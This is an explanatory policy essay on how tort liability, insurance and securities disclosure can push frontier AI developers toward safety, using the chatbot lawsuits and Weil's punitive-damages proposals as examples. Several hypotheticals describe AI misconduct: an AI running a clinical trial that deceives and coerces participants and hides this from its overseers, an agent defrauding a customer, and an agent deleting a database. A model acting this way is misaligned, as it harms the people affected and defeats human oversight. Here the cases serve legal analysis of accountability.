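# Liability, insurance and securities disclosure as indirect controls on frontier AI development

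## How liability, insurance and disclosure influence a company without a ban

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026, no US federal law required these companies to get permission before releasing a model. Federal safeguards were largely voluntary, according to Tam's *United States*. Bills that would require audits and pre-release evaluations had not passed Congress, although California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

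Existing liability law, insurance and securities disclosure rules can each make a dangerous choice more expensive for an AI developer than a careful one, without forbidding anyone to build or release a model. People injured by a product can sue its maker. Insurers decide whether to cover the maker's risks and how much to charge. Securities law requires public companies to tell investors what could go wrong.

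### What a developer decides, and who bears the risk

A developer chooses what to train, how long to test it, which safeguards to add, when to release it and to whom, and how much to spend on protecting the model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) from theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces much of the danger from AI to such choices. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release after the model found and exploited thousands of software vulnerabilities in tests, according to Sellers's *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. In November, the company said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), according to Common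 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Steps like these take time and reduce the developer's revenue, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. If a terrorist group uses a model to build a biological weapon, the victims are mostly people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats this as the core policy problem of frontier AI. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax can do that for carbon dioxide, because every ton does roughly the same measurable damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil thinks the risk added by one AI developer's action is hard to measure beforehand, but any harm will often be traceable to a particular system,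 which favours making the developer pay afterwards.

Competition makes the problem worse. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a race for a market that may be worth trillions of dollars, in which a company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost while its rivals share the results. Trout also argues that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the risk of rare disasters. He works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has an interest in the remedy he proposes, though he completed the underlying research before he joined. Developers have their own reasons to be careful, including their reputations, but Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that thezvi quotes with approval in *On Dario’s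 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Liability and the price of carelessness

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue and recover money. The most common kind is negligence, where the defendant pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Product liability law covers harm caused by defects. A product can be defective because a unit departs from its intended design, because the design is needlessly dangerous, or because a warning is missing or inadequate.

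"Reasonable care" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). H2O's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* describes how careless towing set several vessels adrift and one of them, a barge, sank with its cargo of flour. The defendant argued that the barge's side had also been careless, because the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand held that the bargee should have been aboard during working hours. He reasoned that if P is the probability of the injury, L its size and B the burden of preventing it, liability depends on "whether B is less than L multiplied by P" (quoted in Whitney, *Economics 319*).

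In an invented example of how the test applies to a developer, a model has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a $50 billion loss, and $20 million of extra testing would halve that chance for the year.

- Expected harm without the testing: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.
- Expected harm with it: 0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million.
- Harm that the testing prevents: $25 million, for a cost of $20 million.

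A company that bore the whole loss would pay for the testing, since it would come out $5 million ahead on average, while a company that bore none of it would skip the testing and save the $20 million. If the developer expects to pay for less than 80 percent of the harm, it would lose money on the testing. It may expect to pay less because victims cannot prove which model hurt them, because some never sue, or because it has too few assets to cover the judgment. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, includes these problems in a formal model and finds that liability alone does not reduce risk by the right amount.

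The cost of a precaution should be compared with the harm it prevents, but people do not always read Hand's sentence that way. Suppose the developer could spend a second $20 million to halve the risk again, from 0.05 to 0.025 percent. The remaining expected harm is $25 million, which exceeds $20 million, so on a literal reading of B < PL the company is negligent if it refuses. But the second round would prevent only $12.5 million of expected harm. Economists compare the cost of each added safeguard with the resulting reduction in expected harm, and by that standard the refusal is reasonable. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand himself applied differs somewhat from the one modern theorists have named after him.

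There is also an ethical dispute about how to calculate L. The usual formula adds up everyone's losses, so it treats a single ruined port worth $50 billion the same as a loss of $10,000 for each of five million people. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* rejects this addition and would compare burdens and losses person by person, starting with whoever bears the heaviest burden and whoever faces the largest expected loss. This could change which precautions are required against harms spread thinly over millions of people, as the harms from some AI failures might well be.

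A careful company owes different amounts under negligence and strict liability. A developer that buys the first round of testing has taken reasonable care, so under negligence it owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, and the public bears the remaining $25 million a year of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer bears that harm too, which gives it a reason to consider whether the model is worth releasing at all and to look for new safety methods. Weil emphasizes the search for new methods because a court applying negligence will mostly ask whether the company followed established practice, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. His opponents worry about innovation. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that courts' mistakes make litigation unpredictable, and that firms that cannot predict what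 they will owe may stay out of activities that would have benefited everyone.

Liability can change a developer's behavior without a lawsuit. A developer that expects to pay damages will change its testing budget long before a case reaches court, but even a severe law will not change that budget if the developer has never thought about liability.

### Insurance as a second decision-maker

An insurer takes over part of a possible loss in return for a regular payment, the premium. Underwriting is the process of assessing an applicant and deciding whether to offer cover, on what terms and at what price. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* lists a standard exclusion for businesses' general liability policies that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage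 and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

With insurance, a developer pays every year for a loss that will probably never happen. In the testing example, an insurer that covered the full $50 billion would need at least $50 million a year to break even, or $25 million if the developer did the extra testing. A $25 million discount would more than cover the testing, which costs $20 million. This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer did the testing and the policy covers most of the loss. With a policy limit of $1 billion, the same testing would lower the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000 a year, and no developer would spend $20 million to get a discount of that size.

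Besides setting prices, an insurer can, according to Trout, make a safety standard a condition of cover, audit or monitor the policyholder, and refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the terms, for example by acting recklessly. A condition can work where a discount is too small, since a developer must meet it to get any cover at all. Its effect depends on how much the developer wants cover. Being refused cover hurts when a law, a lender or a large customer requires insurance. Trout recalls that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism risk and major construction projects stalled, because bank loans often required such cover. A rich developer that faces no such requirement can go without insurance.

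Insurance can also create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else bears the cost of an accident. A developer with full cover, a flat premium and no inspections has less reason to test than one with no insurance. Trout concedes this but argues that insurers tend to reduce harm when the insured party was already taking too little care, which he believes is true of frontier developers. Even a premium based only on a company's size and scale of deployment makes it more expensive to expand a risky activity, though it doesn't reward the company for taking precautions.

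### Disclosure, investors and the cost of money

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public first files a registration statement, the S-1, which includes risk factors that could make the investment lose value. The company must not misstate material facts or mislead investors by omitting them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For example, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity to cover it, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

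Disclosure can affect how a company tests its models in two ways. First, investors who learn of a serious risk may pay less for the shares, so the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and lenders may charge more interest. Managers who foresee this have a reason to reduce the risk before they have to disclose it. Second, if a company hides a material fact and the share price falls when the truth comes out, investors can sue for their losses. Directors may be among the defendants, so those who must sign a statement about the company's testing have good reason to ask how it is done.

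Investors, however, care about losses to the company. If they expect a $50 billion disaster to cost the developer $5 billion in damages and lost business, they will lower their valuation of the company by $5 billion, even if the filing accurately describes the rest of the harm. Disclosure therefore makes the share price reflect harm to others only to the extent that liability, regulation or angry customers would have made the company bear the loss anyway. A company can also satisfy the law by describing a danger frankly without reducing it.

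### Blocking a release directly

The alternative is for a public authority to decide. On June 10, 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that the United States treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks, and Amodei writes that release should be "blocked or reversed" if a model fails to meet high safety standards. Sellers quotes an analyst, Holger Mueller, who saw the proposal as a market leader's wish to freeze the market, and notes that the proposed rules closely resemble what Anthropic already does.

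A block of this kind does not depend on whether the developer could pay for a disaster or whether anyone would survive to sue. But someone has to decide beforehand which models to test, what to test them for, how to test them, and how much danger is too much. Anthropic's later draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Neely points out that the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof will matter more than those figures. The model in the testing example could cause fifty times the threshold damage, but a judge might well not call a 0.1 percent yearly chance imminent, and the model would then go on sale. If liability worked as intended, the developer would still face $50 million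 a year in expected damages.

The authority also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal body, CAISI, must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block it. Under that framework, the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline, so the evaluation requirement constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with them.

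Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information they need, and says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency rules in earlier years. Weil uses the same point to argue for liability, since a regulator must judge a model before anything has happened, whereas a jury examines a specific system after a specific failure. Weil is right about the jury, but someone still has to estimate the risk in advance. Under liability the developer must do so, and under negligence it must also guess what a court will later call reasonable. An insurer must quantify the risk before it sells a policy. Investors need less technical detail than either, but they depend on managers who know about the risk and describe it honestly. Indirect control thus leaves the estimate to people who may be better placed to make it and who lose money if they get it wrong, but a developer that underestimates the danger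 will still spend too little on safety under any of these arrangements.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know more about the risk than any agency, which favours liability, but the worst harms could exceed what any company owns, which favours rules set in advance. Using an earlier model, Shavell finds that combining the two is generally better than relying on either alone, and Amodei takes the same view in his November essay.

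The harder disagreement is over how safety standards and tort liability should fit together. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that complying with a standard should sometimes end liability altogether and sometimes only reduce the penalty, so that firms can predict what they would owe. Amodei wants compliance to give no protection from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's approach has little downside if a mandatory test catches most of the danger, but if the test misses dangers, the protection removes the developer's financial reason to spend $20 million looking for them.

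## What current liability law demands of frontier developers

Frontier developers in the United States already face tort liability, although no statute sets out a general scheme for them. Tort law applies unless a statute overrides it, and no statute exempts software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Section 230, the federal law that shields website owners from liability for what their users post, does not cover software in general. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers both models that inflict large-scale harm themselves and models that people use to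 inflict it.

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. According to Lawfare, the plaintiff must prove that the claim is more likely true than not. Negligence is mostly state law, so the outcome can differ between states.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because her doctors cannot see her records, and her family sues the developer.

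### Duty, and the losses it leaves out

The family should be able to show the first element of negligence, that the developer owed a duty of care. Negligence law requires people to take care when they create a foreseeable risk of physical injury, and developers know that criminals may use models to write malware. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to a chatbot company that a mother sued over her son's suicide. Under Florida law, a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", as long as the defendant can control the risk. The company argued that it had no special relationship with the boy, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody, but the court let the claim proceed because the mother had plausibly alleged that releasing the app created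 a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

Financial losses are harder to recover. Suppose a laboratory near the hospital loses a week's income because the hospital cannot send it samples. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, because the laboratory has suffered no injury or property damage. Negligence law imposes a duty to prevent such losses only in narrow circumstances, so a cyberattack that halted trade across a region could leave most of the people who lost money without a claim. The duty to prevent emotional harm is similarly limited.

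Ramakrishnan worries that negligence law leaves a gap for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has lost only money, so under existing negligence doctrine the developer owes nothing, and neither does anyone else. If a human salesman had committed the fraud, the customer could at least sue him. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be a tort or crime if a person engaged in it.

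Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks AI is also well suited to respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. The customer would then not have to prove that the developer was careless. But a court would first have to decide that the agent itself did wrong, and fraud requires an intent to deceive, which judges may be unwilling to find in a model.

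### Proving that the developer was careless

The patient's family must next identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as testing the model's ability to write malware, filtering suspicious requests or checking who gets access. Under the Hand formula, the precaution must cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. Most of the evidence is in the developer's records, which US procedure lets plaintiffs demand, but they need money and expert help to interpret them.

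Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious AI behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But finding it is expensive and uncertain, which lowers the settlement they can get and may stop some from suing. He suggests that courts let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction, as they already do in some accidents under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). This would help the victims of a chatbot more than the patient's family, because a model that answers an innocent-looking programming question that a criminal has split off from a larger plan may have worked exactly as a careful developer intended.

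A developer can also argue that nobody could have anticipated what the model did. If no reasonable test would have revealed the behaviour, the developer was not careless in failing to find it, and the victim bears the loss. This defence may come up more often with agents. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that an agent can take a harmful path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Yao would keep the ordinary rules on defects and warnings where a person simply uses an agent as a tool, but would treat cases differently where the agent drifts on its own or plans together with its user. Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. Few developers could predict the exact commands an agent would use to delete a customer's database, but any of them could predict that an agent with access to databases will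 sometimes damage one.

### Causation when someone else stands in between

The family also has to show that a careful developer would have prevented the death. If the criminal could have got the same malware from a rival's model, or written it without help, the developer's carelessness made no difference. Investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote it. For some untraceable products, US courts have used market-share liability, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its sales. Lior believes this could be useful for AI, though it has so far been rejected or neglected. Market-share liability works best when every manufacturer sold the same dangerous product. Frontier models have different safeguards, so a careful developer with a large market share would pay for harm caused by a careless rival's model.

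Even if the causal link is clear, a developer is liable only for harm that was a foreseeable consequence of its conduct, a requirement called proximate cause. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer would argue that the criminal's deliberate act was the real cause. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but it is weak when the crime is the danger the developer should have guarded against. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, so it would struggle to argue that a later cyberattack using the model was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence can cover a developer that carelessly gives a highly dangerous model to the wrong user, or fails to protect it from theft, even if the model has no defect. In California, a 2025 statute bars defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense.

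A deployer, a company that builds a developer's model into its own product, may retrain the model, remove its refusals or connect it to a bank's payment system. The more the deployer changes, the more easily the developer can attribute any harm to those changes. In *Garcia*, Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the chatbot app, and that its role as an investor and service provider did not make it liable for aiding the app's maker. The court let most of the claims against Google go forward. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats this part of the case as a test of whether a company that supplies a language model can be liable as a component maker.

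If the family proves all of this, the developer owes damages for the death. A court can sometimes add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter, but Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits them. He considers that limit and the need to prove negligence the two main shortfalls of existing law, and would apply strict liability instead.

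### Whether a model is a product

Product liability could spare a victim some of this proof. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff must show, depending on the state, either that the product was less safe than consumers can legitimately expect or that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the missing warning caused the injury. In Florida, a user who did not read the warnings or already knew of the danger loses such a claim. Claims over misuse will depend mostly on the product's design, because warnings do little for the hospital patient, who never dealt with the developer, and a criminal will ignore them.

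These claims require the model to be a product, not a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cites earlier decisions that rejected such claims over a video game and *Dungeons & Dragons* literature. Courts disagree about social media. A California state court found Facebook closer to a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims over defects in how the platforms work. When a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, a Florida trial court treated the app as a product.

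According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled the matter for software. The American Law Institute may provide a more uniform answer, since judges often follow its summaries of the common law. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's project on the subject, and Ramakrishnan is one of the scholars leading the drafting.

Even a clear win for plaintiffs on this point would leave gaps. Product liability depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it would exclude models that cause harm while their developers use them internally, stolen copies, and many open releases, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan also objects that product law examines the finished product and the interests of consumers. For a frontier model, the worst mistake may be a poor testing procedure, and the victims may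 be people who never used the model.

### The chatbot lawsuits

The first large group of tort suits over general-purpose models concerns conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. He took his own life in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with them. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

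In May 2025 the court held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. The design defects she alleged included the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms. The distinction between defects and ideas is harder to apply to a model's answers than to an age check. If a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, the explanation is information, but the lack of a filter that would have caught the request is a design choice, so a plaintiff's lawyers would naturally build the claim around the filter.

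The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, which could have ended the case. The court was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at such an early stage. It dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused the death. It also does not bind state courts, because it came from a federal trial court. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, Ramakrishnan notes, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

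In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes their claims of defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence, deceptive business practices and wrongful death. The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own monitoring systems, which allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, while the conversations continued. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

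In a reply filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of service, used ChatGPT as a minor without a parent's consent, and got around its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. This account comes from *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, by Orlins, a fierce critic of the company. With these arguments, OpenAI mainly disputes causation and shifts part of the blame to the user.

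Seven more families sued OpenAI in California state courts in November 2025. Four of the suits concern suicides, and three concern delusions that led to inpatient psychiatric care. The delusion cases will test how far courts compensate mental harm when nobody has died.

A December 2025 suit against OpenAI comes closer to the hospital example because the victim took no part in the conversations. The executor of Suzanne Adams's estate brought it after her son killed her and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The California courts later consolidated the suit with a dozen others against the company, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The dozen probably include *Raine* and the seven November suits. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit on behalf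 of the son's estate.

*Raine* and the seven suits were apparently still undecided in late 2026, and lawyers filed three more in San Francisco in October, as IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His parents want damages and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Unlike damages, a court order imposing those restrictions would control the product directly.

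### Safety frameworks as evidence

Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication. Her parents base much of their case on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behaviour. It does not let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a hard limit and could have used one here (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). OpenAI, which had not yet answered in court, said that Wan used a model it has since discontinued.

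Statutes and industry standards help a jury decide what reasonable care would have been. Breaching one can be evidence of negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force.

In the hospital case, suppose the developer's published framework promised a test for malware before every release, and staff skipped the test for one update. The family could use the promise to show that the developer thought the test worthwhile and affordable. They would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the problem, and that a reasonable developer would then have fixed or withheld the update. If the developer had made no such promise, but all its large rivals ran such a test, the family could point to their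 practice instead.

A developer that followed its framework can cite that in its defence, but it may still lose, because a jury can find that the framework was too weak or that the whole industry was careless. The weight courts give to standards has had little attention. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions because they think the debate over AI standards concentrates on regulatory compliance and misses how standards work in tort cases.

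California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks therefore also gives future plaintiffs evidence. The legislature's findings, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tie public safety partly to developers' taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A developer's lawyers may prefer vague commitments to ones that a plaintiff could show the company had broken.

### The European Union's new product rules

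The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, a question US courts are still arguing about. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, makes software a product, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. Like US courts, it distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products, but a product that is substantially modified, even through an update, counts as new.

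An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, for example by children. According to the preamble, a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should still be liable for the resulting harm. The binding text, however, exempts a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A frontier developer could well argue that no existing test would have revealed a hidden tendency in its model. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of products if the public interest justifies it.

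The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

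Under these rules, the criminal's role in the hospital case would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive does not allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the damage. The family would still have to show that the model was defective, and a model that answers a well-disguised request may not be defective. If a deployer had substantially modified the model outside the developer's control, the deployer would count as a manufacturer too. Contracts cannot limit what the developer owes injured people, and national laws may not cap it.

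The directive compensates only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. Only natural persons can claim, so the hospital, its suppliers and every other business would need another legal basis. Even natural persons cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work or data they use professionally. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive, though national law may compensate them in other ways. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

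A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring claims under national law. Courts would have presumed causation where a failure to comply with the rules had led to harm, and could have ordered disclosure of training and operational data. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, as it saw no prospect of agreement among member states, and confirmed the withdrawal that October, according to the website AI Standard of Care. Someone who suffers a loss outside the product directive, such as discrimination by an AI system, must therefore rely on existing national rules.

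### What developers must do now, and the disasters the law reaches poorly

A developer that wants to limit its liability under these rules has to test for foreseeable misuse and malfunction, act on the results, protect children, choose carefully who may use its most dangerous models, and guard the weights. It also needs records that would persuade a jury it did these things. In the EU it has reason to keep supplying safety updates, because it remains liable for defects caused by their absence.

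It is hard to tell how much of this developers do because of liability. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the lawsuits, from its consumer app in February 2026. But critics had also called the model overly agreeable, and the company had newer models to offer.

The lawsuits so far have involved identifiable victims, and in many of them the chat logs survive. An AI-assisted pandemic might leave no traceable logs, and each of its millions of victims would have to connect their illness to one developer's carelessness. A collapse of payment systems would cause mostly economic losses. If a developer uses a model only inside a US laboratory, any harm it causes falls outside US product liability and very likely outside the EU directive, so victims would have to sue for negligence. A near miss gives nobody a claim, even if the model was very dangerous.

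Liability can also discourage developers from researching risks. A developer that investigates a new risk creates documents that a plaintiff can later use to show the harm was foreseeable, while one that never looked can truthfully say it did not know. A court may hold that a reasonable developer would have looked, but the plaintiff must still show what an investigation would have found. Since society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure the investigation takes place.

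*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) proposes more modest near-term steps, including structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers. This protection would help outsiders study models that are already public, but it would help less with unreleased models, which outsiders can test only if the developer gives them access.

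## Proposals to make developers pay for catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil of Touro Law has proposed two changes to US tort law to address disasters that it now handles poorly. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from their most dangerous systems. If such a system caused an accident small enough for the developer to pay for, the victims could also collect punitive damages for the much larger disaster the developer had risked. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil calls this second change pulling the expected liability forward.

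### Why Weil wants strict liability

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", which leaves the plaintiff with no precaution to name. He also thinks negligence law will not treat the release itself as careless if the developer took proper care in carrying it out.

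A developer might run every known test and still believe its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If Gabriel Weil is right, the developer can release the model and owe nothing when the remaining fault injures someone. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he would want such a developer to wait, perhaps six months, until researchers have better tools for seeing how a model works inside.

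Strict liability would give a developer a reason to wait, and US law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which remain highly risky even when everyone takes care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's popular version of the argument, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. A judge would decide whether training or deploying a given model is abnormally dangerous. If one company trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third sold it, the victim could sue all three, but only those whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable. The others would be liable only if they were negligent.

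Strict liability still fails for the worst disasters, because nobody could collect full damages. Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs, and even a lesser catastrophe might destroy the courts. Even if the courts survived, a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt after paying a small part of what it owed. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper put the limit of insurable harm at $1 trillion. He proposes that courts start with a low limit and let developers prove they could insure more. If a developer produced a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount, and anything larger would count as uninsurable risk.

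### The formula for punitive damages

Weil illustrates his solution with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil reasons that the company was lucky the system exposed its bad behaviour when it could do only limited damage, since nobody there could have counted on that.

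Some accidents have more to do with catastrophic risk than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that this plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, meaning the probability of each possible disaster times its size, added together.
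- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of disaster by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

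Suppose that N is $100 million and a model has injured two people, each of whom suffered $1 million of harm. It deceived the first, and the precautions that would have prevented the deception would also do a lot to prevent a disaster, so the elasticity is 0.8. It gave the second a wrong dose because of an arithmetic error, and better arithmetic would do little to prevent a disaster, so the elasticity is 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.5. Each plaintiff suffered half of the total harm, so the first receives $100 million × 0.5 × (0.8/0.5) = $80 million, and the second receives $100 million × 0.5 × (0.2/0.5) = $20 million. This gives the developer four times as much reason to prevent the deception as to prevent the arithmetic error.

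The two awards add up to N, and they always will if EA is an average weighted by each plaintiff's damages. The elasticities therefore affect how the plaintiffs divide the money but not the total. If every accident a model caused were an arithmetic slip, the developer would still pay the full $100 million, even though fixing the slips would hardly reduce the risk it was paying for.

### How much to charge when the accident was unlikely

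Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. A court might be able to make the developer pay for that risk only after a related accident that the developer could afford to compensate. If that accident has a 1 percent chance of happening, the punitive damages have to be $10 billion, because a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $100 million on average.

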